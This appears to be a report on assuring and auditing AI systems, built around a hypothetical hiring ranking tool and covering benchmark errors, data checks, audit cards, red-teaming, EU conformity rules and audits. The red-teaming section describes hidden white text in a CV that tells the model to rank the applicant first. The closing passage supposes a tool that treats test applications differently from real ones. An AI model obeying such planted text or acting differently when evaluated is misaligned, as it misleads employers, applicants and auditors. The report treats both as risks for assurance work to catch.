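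For each item they made three edits to the format, three to the wording and three to an attribute the benchmark is about. They then divided the average change from the attribute edits by the average change from the format or wording edits, whichever was larger. Suppose deleting a qualification moves the ranking tool's scores by 0.30 on average, reformatting by 0.02 and rewording by 0.03. The ratio is 10, so the tool reacts much more to qualifications than to style. The ratio ignores direction, so a tool that preferred applicants without the licence could also get a 10.

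Li and colleagues sorted their mistakes into five types, all of which produced believable numbers.

In some cases the edits never reached the models. One edit changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program built its own copy of the question without the change. This happened every time on TruthfulQA and BBQ, so the edit appeared to have no effect on the models' answers.

The scoring program looked for answers by matching patterns in the models' text, and it sometimes missed them. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, it found an answer only 44% of the time and marked the rest wrong. An edit that changed Qwen's writing style could therefore change its score without changing its answers.

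The most alarming mistakes were in the scoring. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the program counted the more stereotyped one as correct. Mistral's score of 99% looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model had almost always chosen the more stereotyped sentence. In an early run on TruthfulQA, Qwen scored 100%, but the program always listed the correct answers first, so any preference for the first option would have inflated the score. Li and colleagues introduced a third scoring error while fixing an earlier fault, and noticed it only when they looked at the raw outputs.

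They also found a faulty margin of error. An earlier program sampled the original items and the edited versions separately, which mixed differences between items into the effect of the edits. Measuring that effect requires comparing each item with its own edited versions.

The fifth type is a mistake of interpretation. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the people in the question change race or sex. Qwen's answers didn't change at all. Qwen may have been perfectly fair, or the benchmark may not have worked, and the ratio would be the same either way. Qwen also answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, and a model that always chose the first option would produce much the same result.

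Li and colleagues then put the ten results through six checks, and none received the top grade, "confirmatory". Three results were ineligible because the edits or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark, three used scoring methods that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks (such as beating random guessing by a clear margin), and two were graded "exploratory".

No result could have earned the top grade, because that required passing all six checks and Li and colleagues had not yet implemented two of them. The two exploratory results, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check that existed. The lack of top grades is therefore not evidence that the five benchmarks are bad. The study does establish that a program can invert a fairness score and still produce a number that looks normal, but two small models are too few to show how common such mistakes are. Li and colleagues want anyone who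 offers benchmark evidence to regulators or customers to publish a log of the faults they found and how much each one changed the results. An employer could reasonably ask the vendor for the same log, and an empty one would probably be cause for concern.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark's scores can be inaccurate even if its software works perfectly, because some of its reference answers may be wrong. The best-known recent case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its questions from experts in many fields, and the leading models at first answered fewer than 10% correctly. Some of the reference answers were wrong, so the difficulty of the questions may not fully explain the low scores.

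FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

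In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with outside experts and several AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, sometimes because experts disagreed or the reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

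These figures call for some caution, partly because Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and so has an interest in how tests score them. They also used disagreement between the models and the answer key as one sign of a bad question. This is efficient, but it finds errors that lower models' scores more readily than errors that raise them, so it will tend to push scores up. Human experts made the final decisions, which should limit the effect.

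HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68% overall, 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge.

The difference between that 68% and a score on the old exam is not a reliable measure of progress. Artificial Analysis had used only the 2,158 old questions without images, but 272 of the 1,000 new ones include an image. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions, and the firm still marks it on all 1,000. Scores on the new exam therefore depend on both a model's knowledge and its ability to process images. The new questions are also public, so they can leak as the old ones could.

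More careful preparation doesn't guarantee a sound test either. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. If widely followed tests can contain this many errors, a vendor's private set of 1,000 labelled applications is worth at least a brief check.

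### What a data quality check covers

In a data quality check, engineers inspect the training or test data itself, and they don't need to run the AI system. For the ranking tool, they would check five things.

Engineers check completeness by counting missing entries. If 6% of applications have no employment dates, the engineers need to know why, because the gaps may come from one website's form or from people who had no job to list. Whole applications can be missing too, such as those that arrived on paper.

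People checking data quality look for duplicates, including near-duplicates in which the same person applied again with a new email address. Duplicates cause leaks between training and test data, and they give some people's applications extra weight in training.

They check timeliness. An application from 2017 may be perfectly accurate and still mislead the tool if the job has since changed.

Coverage means having enough examples of each group of people the tool will rank. The engineers try to count applications by sex, age, ethnicity and disability. A vendor that removed names for privacy and never asked about ethnicity may be unable to count applications by ethnicity.

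Accuracy of labels takes the most work, because somebody has to read the applications again. The vendor has 20,000 of them, so an experienced recruiter rereads a random sample of 400 and finds 12 with the wrong label. That is 3%. By the same formula as before, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 1.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 4.7%. In the full set this means somewhere between 270 and 930 wrong labels. (With so few errors the simple formula is a little off, and a better one gives 1.7% to 5.2%.)

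The sample has to be random for this to work. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder instead gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older and widely used benchmark, to 12 AI models and investigated 69 disputed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The official answer was wrong in 63 cases. This is an excellent way to find errors to fix, but it doesn't show that 91% of MMLU's answers are wrong, because the 69 questions were chosen for being disputed. It also doesn't show that only 63 are wrong, since the models may share a mistake with the answer key.

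Wrong labels also make the test score less certain. If 3% of the 1,000 test labels are wrong, 30 applications have the wrong label. If the tool was right about all 30 but was marked wrong, its real accuracy is 90%. If it reproduced all 30 mistakes, its real accuracy is 84%. The 87% score could therefore be off by up to 3 points either way because of wrong labels, on top of the 2 points for sampling, though vendors seldom mention this.

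An average error rate can also hide a cluster of errors. Suppose 40 of the 400 applications came from people who trained abroad, and all 12 wrong labels were among them because recruiters hadn't recognised the qualifications. The error rate would be 3% overall, but 30% for people who trained abroad and zero for everybody else.

### Clean data that misrepresents applicants

The vendor could fix all these faults and still have data that misrepresents the people who apply. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a summary of what commenters wanted evaluators to examine, lists data quality and representativeness as separate items. They are separate because an evaluator can find gaps and duplicates by looking at the data alone, but judging representativeness requires comparing the data with the people it is supposed to represent.

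If the vendor collected the applications from London technology firms, they may be complete, current and correctly labelled, and still be a poor guide to who would make a good care worker in Hull. The data contain no errors, so the problem arises only when an employer in Hull buys the tool.

The labels can also accurately record bad decisions. Suppose recruiters at one firm routinely rejected women who had taken several years off work, and the database correctly records those rejections. A checker who compares the database with the recruiters' notes will find no errors, but one who asks an experienced recruiter to judge each application afresh might find hundreds, unless that recruiter has the same habit. The checker therefore has to decide what counts as a correct label before reporting an error rate.

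The vendor might try to avoid this by using job performance in place of recruiters' opinions, but it can only observe the performance of people who were hired. Cleaning the data won't reveal how the rejected applicants would have done. If recruiters hired only exceptional applicants from one group and ordinary ones from another, members of the first group will appear in the data to be better at the job.

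A more ordinary problem is that overall accuracy can hide poor results for small groups. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 test applications came from people under 55 and 50 from older people, which may match the proportions in the vendor's records. The tool classifies 850 of the younger applicants correctly (89%) but only 20 of the older ones (40%), so its overall accuracy is again 87%. The engineers would see the problem if they reported the groups separately, but with only 50 older applicants, the 40% figure has a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way. To measure it more precisely, they would need more applications from older people than a representative sample of this size would contain.

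### Pass marks, versions and reliance

Suppose the vendor has done all of this well and tells the employer that its tool scored 87%, that 97% of the labels are accurate and that it has removed the duplicates. The employer still can't tell from this whether to buy the tool.

Somebody has to decide what score is good enough, and statistics can't settle that. The vendor's product manager may have set a pass mark of 85% before the test, or may have seen the 87% afterwards and decided it was enough. NTIA makes this point about bias, where a tester can measure a difference between groups but has to look to the law and norms of the field to decide whether it counts as problematic discrimination.

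The employer also needs to know whether the vendor tested the version it is selling, because the brochure would use the same name for both versions. The vendor may have run the test in March and retrained the model in May. If the tool uses a large language model, the engineers might have tested it at maximum effort and then switched to low effort to save money. That could make a large difference, judging by the gap between 58 and 35 for Claude Opus 5.5.

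Finally, the vendor may have run only a rough test for its own use, and the employer usually can't repeat it, because the applications are confidential and the model is a trade secret.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard way to report this missing context. An audit card is a short document, or a section of a longer report, that accompanies evaluation results. It covers six subjects, which they drew from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with experts. An honest card for the ranking tool might look like this.

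| Subject | What to report | What the vendor might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Examiners' expertise and background | Two of our engineers, neither of whom has worked in recruitment |
| What | Scope, purpose, and when the result goes out of date | Version 4.2, for shortlisting office staff; void if we retrain the model |
| How | Procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1,000 past applications with recruiters' labels; pass mark of 85%, set by the product manager before the test |
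| Access | Access to the system, time and money | Full access to model and data; three working days |
| Integrity | How the examiners were chosen and who paid them | Chosen and paid by us; their bonus depends on the launch date |
| Review | Independent review and how to send corrections | No outside review; corrections to the address below |

Throughout the card, the examiners should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their evidence. For the ranking tool, the main assumption is that past recruiters' decisions are a fair guide to who is suitable. The entry on when a result goes out of date is especially useful. Staufer and colleagues suggest that a result could stop being valid after further training, a change to the system's components or a new context of use, so an employer in Hull would learn from the card that the vendor had tested the tool for someone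 else's use.

In practice, companies and outside evaluators leave much of this out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (reported in full). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the examiners evaluated and 1.15 on how they did it. Outsiders would most want to know about access and integrity before relying on someone else's test, but the reports averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity, which covers who chose the examiners and who paid them.

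The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. An evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the methods, and explained why, would get full marks for review. The vendor's card above would score rather well, even though it describes three days' work by people with a financial interest in the result. The card is still more useful than a brochure that claims 87% accuracy, because the employer can see what is wrong with the test. But the employer has only the vendor's word that the engineers did what the card describes.

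## Other forms of assurance

An employer who wants more than the vendor's own test scores has options besides a full audit. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes six techniques: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit (checking whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law), conformity assessment and formal verification. In July 2026, the OECD's catalogue entry for this guidance, *Introduction to AI Assurance* (2026), still gave the guidance's date as February 2024. The list omits several practices that AI companies and their customers often use, including red-teaming, certification and monitoring after launch.

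Formal verification usually means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. An engineer might prove that changing an applicant's name never changes her score. But nobody can write a mathematical specification of a good care worker, so the other practices are more useful to the employer.

### Impact assessments and red-teaming

In an impact assessment, people try to work out whom a system could affect and how, usually before launch. The organisation that builds or uses the system normally does this itself and produces a document listing the likely harms and how it plans to address them. The vendor's data protection impact assessment is a narrow example. The EU's AI Act will also require some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows them to reuse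 parts of a data protection assessment.

An impact assessment is largely a forecast. A public hospital that bought the ranking tool might reasonably worry in its assessment that the tool marks down people who took time off to care for a relative, but it would still not know whether the tool does so. The people writing the assessment also choose which risks it covers. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that organisations can use this freedom to avoid the topics that reflect worst on their own products.

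Red-teamers attack a system to make it fail. They may be employees, hired specialists or volunteers, and they record the attacks that worked. If the ranking tool uses a large language model, a red-teamer might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to put this applicant first. A successful attack proves that the tool has a weakness, but even two hundred failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it has none, since a real applicant may think of something the testers didn't. The vendor also can't use the success rate to estimate how often applicants will cheat, because red-teamers choose the attacks they expect to work.

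Bogen points out that companies red-team for two reasons. To discover unexpected harms, they need a varied group of people who can use the system freely in realistic situations. To test a particular safeguard, they may do better with a few specialists and a fixed procedure. A vendor that writes only that it "red-teamed" its tool hasn't told the employer which it did. If red-teaming shows that hidden text can affect the tool, the problem remains until somebody changes the tool to ignore that text.

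### Review by a separate team

Large companies often organise internal review into "three lines of defence". The developers manage the risks of their own work, a risk or compliance team sets rules and oversees the developers, and internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs. The second and third lines report to managers or the board, and customers seldom see the reports.

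The vendor's risk team could ask why the engineers ran the four-fifths test on the top 100 applicants when most customers interview 200. It could also read the code and talk frankly to the person who wrote it, which outsiders can rarely do. But managers decide what the team may examine and whether to act on its findings. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations. She adds that company lawyers may discourage written records, in case a regulator later demands them. The employer should be cautious if the vendor says its internal review went well, because the employer would probably not have heard about a review that went badly.

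A developer can also let outsiders evaluate a system before release. These evaluators produce test results and sometimes a public report. METR, a research organisation, has tested models with leading AI companies in this way, but it has said that people should not regard this work as meaningful oversight. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) test their models before release. Neither side disclosed the details, citing "commercial sensitivities", so others could not tell how freely the institute could work.

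The vendor could do something similar by lending version 4.2 of its tool to a university laboratory for two weeks. The researchers might find faults while they were still easy to fix, but they could not find out how the employer's recruiters would use the ranking. Some recruiters might read every application anyway, and others might never look past the first page of results. The vendor might also change the tool between the evaluation and the launch.

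### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under the AI Act, a company must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. It has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so they cover the ranking tool.

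For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment alone, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool, and plans to monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Regulators can investigate later, but no outsider has to look at the tool before it goes on sale.

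The exception within Annex III is biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition. Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), providers of these systems that have applied the EU's harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are available, can either assess themselves or use a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Other providers of these systems must use a notified body. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Unless the others are published in time, biometric companies may have to use a notified body.

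AI systems in products such as medical devices follow the conformity procedure for the product. The European Union clarified in 2026 that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product's rules allow manufacturers who follow harmonised standards to assess themselves, they may still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

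| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring tools and most other Annex III systems | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body if the provider has applied the standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own rules require | 2 August 2028 |

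The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that launches the ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it to private employers without any conformity assessment. A vendor that retrains its tool every few months might have to argue about whether retraining is a significant change.

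The Act requires the vendor to look for bias and take steps against it, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. A tool with a ratio of 0.77 would not automatically fail, so even a properly completed assessment doesn't assure the employer that the tool selects groups at similar rates.

### Certificates and test reports

In certification, a third party attests that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. The certifier examines the evidence, often through an audit, and issues a certificate that the holder can show to customers. AI vendors can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a smaller check every year.

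Suppose the vendor has one of these certificates, valid until 2028, and a report from an independent laboratory that found in March that version 4.2 selected women at 0.91 times the rate of men. Both documents are favourable. The employer learns from the certificate that the vendor had a sound way of managing AI when the certifier looked, and from the test report how one version of the tool treated one set of applications.

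In May the vendor retrains the tool, and the ratio for version 4.3 falls to 0.77, which fails the four-fifths test. The certificate is still valid, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to monitor and evaluate its AI but doesn't set a pass mark for fairness. The test report is still correct, but it describes a version the vendor no longer sells. The employer could read both documents and still buy the tool without knowing that it fails the test.

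Conversely, a vendor with no procedures might score 0.91 by luck, and would have no way of noticing if the score later fell. The certificate is at least a reason to expect that the vendor retested the tool in May, so the employer should ask for the result.

A certificate for the tool itself would be closer to a test report, because the certifier would have examined the product. ForHumanity's draft scheme for hiring tools is an example. But a certificate normally records only that the tool passed. Under a threshold of 0.8, tools with ratios of 0.81 and 0.99 would get the same certificate, and an employer choosing between them would want to see the actual ratios.

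### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. People use the broader term "assurance case" when the main claim is about something else, such as fairness. The company responsible for the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or independent expert looks for flaws in it. Britain extended the practice to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Researchers have since proposed safety cases for advanced AI, where the main claim might be that a model cannot help someone make a dangerous weapon.

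For the ranking tool, the main claim might be that version 4.2 is fair enough for shortlisting office staff at one named employer. The vendor would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each:

- The tool doesn't put women at a serious disadvantage. The evidence is a selection ratio of 0.91 with a cut-off of 100 applicants.
- Applicants with unusual CVs reach a human. The evidence is a month of records from a trial.
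- The vendor will notice if the tool gets worse. The evidence is its schedule for retesting.

It would also have to explain why these three claims are enough to establish the main one. This explanation is the most useful part, because it lets a critic see exactly where to challenge the argument. If the employer plans to interview 200 people, the evidence for the first claim uses the wrong cut-off. There is also no claim about disabled applicants, so the argument is incomplete even if all three claims are true. A folder of test results might have the same gaps, but they would be harder to spot.

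The weakness of a safety case is that its writers already know what conclusion they want. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise and had suffered from a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, since the type had been flying for over 30 years. Having someone else review the argument helps only if they are willing to reject it.

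### Monitoring in use

Once the tool is in service, the vendor and the employer can monitor how it affects real applicants and produce logs, regular statistics and reports of problems. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan. The European Union no longer plans to impose a single template for these plans, and the European Commission will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

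Monitoring is the only practice here that covers the employer's own applicants and recruiters, but a single employer may have too few of them to learn much. Suppose 30 men and 30 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 6 men and 4 women. The selection ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths test. If the employer had interviewed one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.83, which passes. The vendor could combine figures from many employers, if those employers agree to share them, but then the average might hide a problem at one of them.

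Monitoring also comes too late for some people. By the time the statistics are clear, the employer has turned down the applicants in them.

### Goals, breadth and independence

Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, argues that people should worry less about what these practices are called and more about what they want the practices to achieve. She sorts the possible goals into four groups.

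To *inform* is to find out what a system is like, what risks it poses, and how large or common they are. To *evaluate* is to judge whether the system or its safeguards are good enough, check whether they meet defined requirements, and prompt fixes where they don't. To *communicate* is to explain the findings to outsiders, or to show them that an organisation has done what they expect. The fourth goal is to *change* what organisations do, for instance by keeping bad systems off the market, arguing publicly that a harm needs attention, or collecting evidence for a lawsuit. The vendor's engineers may only want to be informed about their tool, while a rejected applicant's lawyer wants the vendor to change it.

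Bogen then compares practices by breadth of inquiry and by independence. Breadth is a continuous scale, but she divides it into four parts:

- *Exploratory* inquiry looks for possible harms without a fixed list. Someone might interview rejected applicants and ask what went wrong.
- *Structured* inquiry works through a defined set of harms, such as the rights in the EU's Charter. At a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, the organisers gave participants 21 categories, from demographic stereotypes to "bad math".
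- *Focused* inquiry examines one harm by several methods, or checks an organisation against procedural requirements. An investigator studying sex discrimination by the ranking tool might test it, read the training data and watch recruiters use it.
- *Specific* inquiry uses a defined metric, benchmark or requirement. The four-fifths test is an example.

Narrow questions tend to prompt people to act. Bogen's example is *Gender Shades*, which measured how often commercial systems misjudged gender from the faces of people of different sexes and skin tones. Three large companies then substantially reduced the disparities, according to its researchers. But a narrow question can be the wrong one, and a precise metric doesn't always settle an argument. An outside monitor examined whether the lender Upstart could have used an equally accurate model with less effect on minority groups. The monitor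 and Upstart never agreed on the method because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty.

Bogen divides independence into low, moderate and high. She considers whether the organisation under examination can control which systems examiners look at, what questions they ask and whether they publish the answers. She also considers whether examiners hope for more work from the organisation. Highly independent examiners have less access, tend to arrive after a system's release, and need a source of funding.

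Bogen treats two audits of hiring companies as moderately independent, although the second was plainly freer than the first. In the first, HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine one of its assessments. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first, and the report didn't state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. In the second, pymetrics funded academics to audit its system through a research grant to their university, paid before they delivered the results. The academics published their contract, budget and audit protocol, and pymetrics could remove only proprietary information, which did not include the findings. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for an apparent conflict of interest.

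Bogen classifies open-ended red-teaming, human rights impact assessments and EU conformity assessments by breadth. This report classifies the other practices below by applying her definitions to how organisations usually carry them out.

| Practice | Usual breadth | Usual independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment | Structured | Low |
| Red-teaming | Exploratory, or specific when testing one safeguard | Low or moderate |
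| Internal review by a separate team | Anything from structured to specific | Low or moderate |
| Outside evaluation before release | Structured to specific | Moderate |
| EU conformity assessment | Focused | Low if the provider does it, moderate with a notified body |
| Certification | Focused | Moderate |
| Safety case | Focused | Low, or moderate after outside review |
| Monitoring in use | Specific, plus complaints about anything | Low |

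An inquiry's breadth and independence vary separately. The vendor's engineers can run a narrow check, such as calculating the four-fifths ratio, and so can an auditor with no financial interest in the vendor. Exploratory work can also be more or less independent. The vendor's staff can spend an afternoon imagining how the tool might hurt people, or a campaign group can interview rejected applicants without telling the vendor. More breadth doesn't make up for a lack of independence, or the reverse. A completely independent auditor who calculates only the four-fifths ratio for sex will not discover that the tool marks down carers, and a wide-ranging workshop by the vendor's staff will not reassure anyone who distrusts the vendor.

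Bogen recommends using the practices to inform one another. For example, if the campaign group's interviews suggest that carers do badly, the engineers can add career breaks to otherwise identical applications and measure how far the scores fall.

Bogen deliberately leaves out of her scheme when a check takes place and whether it covers a model, people's use of it or the organisation behind it. The second omission matters for the employer. A certificate for the vendor's management system and a laboratory's report on the vendor's tool could be equally independent, and both could rest on narrow, well-defined requirements, but only the report would be about the tool itself.

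### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to examine the organisation and the system together. They built a four-part prototype that an outside examiner could use for many kinds of AI.

The first is a responsibility matrix. It sets out how much each of six groups should be involved at each stage of a system's life, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it in use. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the people the system affects. For the ranking tool, the end-users would be the employer's recruiters, and the affected people would be applicants.

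The second component is an interview protocol, with questions for each group about each stage. The examiner is also supposed to collect the data, source code, models and documentation.

The third is a maturity matrix, which the examiner uses to grade the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for the process and one for the outcome. On whether the system suits the organisation, a team that never asked how people currently do the job gets "lagging" for process. The outcome is "lagging" if the old way of working is better on every relevant count. The vendor might do well on process and badly on outcome if it studied the employer's recruiters carefully but then built something slower than their checklist. Kim and colleagues weight the topics equally so that the matrix suits any kind of system, but for a hiring tool most people would probably care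 more about discrimination than about workflow.

The fourth component is a report template, with recommendations and an overall grade. The lowest grade means the examiner did not get enough access. The next means the system falls short of baseline expectations, the third means it meets them without evidence of best practice, and the highest means it meets best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it, used what they learned to develop the matrix, and filled gaps in the interview questions. They then interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Three of the seven were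 end-users, but none was a person in need of housing.

The interviews revealed that the company had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite thin evidence that the tool would work. Nobody had consulted the intended users properly, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, so some knowledge had been lost. Kim and colleagues concluded that an organisation that can afford only one outside assessment may benefit most from having it before building anything.

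They also gave a ten-minute presentation to six experts and asked for their opinions. Three worked in financial services, two at a car company and one at a non-profit. Most found the framework thorough and thought professionals could learn it easily. One considered it too general, another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and some warned that different examiners might reach different judgements. A lawyer at the car company could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

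This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and the experts judged a presentation rather than using the framework. Nobody compared the framework with an ordinary project review, which might also have revealed that the users didn't want the tagging tool. PwC, which sells assurance, helped fund the work.

The biggest limitation is that Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation from either organisation. They therefore tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the part of the framework that deals with outcomes. An examiner who had only interviews and followed the overall grading scale strictly would have to give the lowest grade, for inadequate access.

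## What a full audit adds

Suppose the employer will buy the ranking tool only if the vendor first submits to a full audit. The vendor's own engineers have already produced an accuracy score of 87%, notes on the data and a four-fifths calculation. The vendor now hires an outside auditing firm that has never advised it.

Two papers by people who had done this kind of work describe what happens next. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* divides an audit into five steps. The auditor learns how the system works, reviews documents that the auditee submits, verifies the evidence in them, publishes a report, and issues a certificate recording whether the system passed. Staff at BABL AI wrote the paper, and the company has used the method commercially since 2022 to audit hiring tools.

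In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) adapted the routine of planning, fieldwork and reporting that auditors use for ordinary computer systems. They tried it on software that recommends settings for a safety-critical machine part and on GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises. Neither trial was a full audit, because the projects came from members of the auditors' own research consortium, but an outside auditor would face much the same practical problems.

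### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditor and the vendor first agree in writing that the audit will cover version 4.3 of the tool, the vendor's procedures for testing and updating it, and how existing customers use it, all over the past twelve months. The engineers' accuracy test had covered one version and one pool of applications, and their data check had covered only the data.

A full audit also needs criteria. For New York City's hiring law, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out 14. Eight concern the comparison of selection rates, including which data the vendor used and which outcome it counted as a success. Three require the vendor to make someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and prove that the person has carried them out. The other three require a proper risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the comparison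 of selection rates, but BABL AI's staff thought numbers alone were a poor guide to discrimination.

For the ranking tool, the two sides settle on four criteria:

- At the cut-offs customers really use, each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's.
- The vendor tests every update before release and holds back any that fails.
- A named manager is accountable for bias and has the power to stop a release.
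- Applications that the tool can't read properly go to a human.

The engineers had measured only selection rates, at a cut-off they chose themselves. They had also assumed that being interviewed was the outcome to measure. An auditor using BABL AI's criteria would make them justify that assumption, since the tool's effect on job offers might be quite different.

### Planning the work

Next the auditor decides where to look. To do this, Benbouzid and colleagues map the system's life cycle, from the original specification through the data and the model to daily use. They colour each stage to show whether they audited it, thought it irrelevant or couldn't audit it. The map shows how much of the system the audit covered, which most test reports don't show.

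The map was incomplete in both trials. The machine-part software was almost ready for sale, and the auditors could not get the original data or all the models used during development because some were no longer accessible. The robot project was too young to have produced enough data, models and records to examine. Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning an audit, and that companies should talk to auditors early, while it is still easy to start keeping records.

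The vendor of the ranking tool could easily fail such a check. Its engineers cleaned the applications they had in March, but if they overwrote the old files each time they retrained the tool, nobody can tell which applications version 4.3 was trained on. Even a competent data quality check may leave no record that an outsider could follow.

The auditor must also decide who does the testing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests herself, from indirect verification, in which the vendor runs them and she examines whether it did so properly. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification is cheaper when a company has many systems and a competent internal team. BABL AI's criteria for New York use the indirect approach, so even an outside audit depends heavily on the quality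 of the vendor's routine tests. Auditors can also combine the two, as this one does.

### What each kind of access reveals

The vendor would prefer to show the auditor as little as possible, partly to protect trade secrets and applicants' personal data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines how much access an auditor needs, comparing access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the learned numbers) and the finished model. The table applies this comparison to the ranking tool and adds access to records and staff, which the two guides to procedure rely on heavily.

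| What the auditor can examine | What she might learn | What she still wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Hardly any applicants were over 55 | How the tool ranks older applicants |
| Training procedure | Engineers trained the tool to predict whom recruiters would telephone | How closely the finished tool follows those recruiters |
| Model skeleton | The tool sorts applicants by type of job before scoring them | What score anybody gets |
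| Outputs of the finished model | Adding a career break to an application lowers its score | Why, and whether the vendor knew |
| Internals of the finished model | Which features of an application drive the score, at least in a simple model | What the developers intended |
| Records and staff | Engineers noticed the effect of career breaks in March and released the tool anyway | How large the effect is now, unless someone measures it |

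Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have black-box access, meaning they can send the finished model inputs of their choice and see the outputs. Their main reason is that the same data or training procedure can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. An auditor who sees only the data or training procedure therefore can't tell how the finished model behaves. Black-box tests also expose few secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after the vendor redesigns the model.

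The results may not reflect how the system behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur say they are guaranteed to. A tool built on a large language model may recognise an artificial application and treat it differently, and the vendor could connect the auditor to a different version from the one it sells. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as future work. For the ranking tool, the auditor can reduce the problem by replaying real applications and checking that the scores match the ones customers received at the time.

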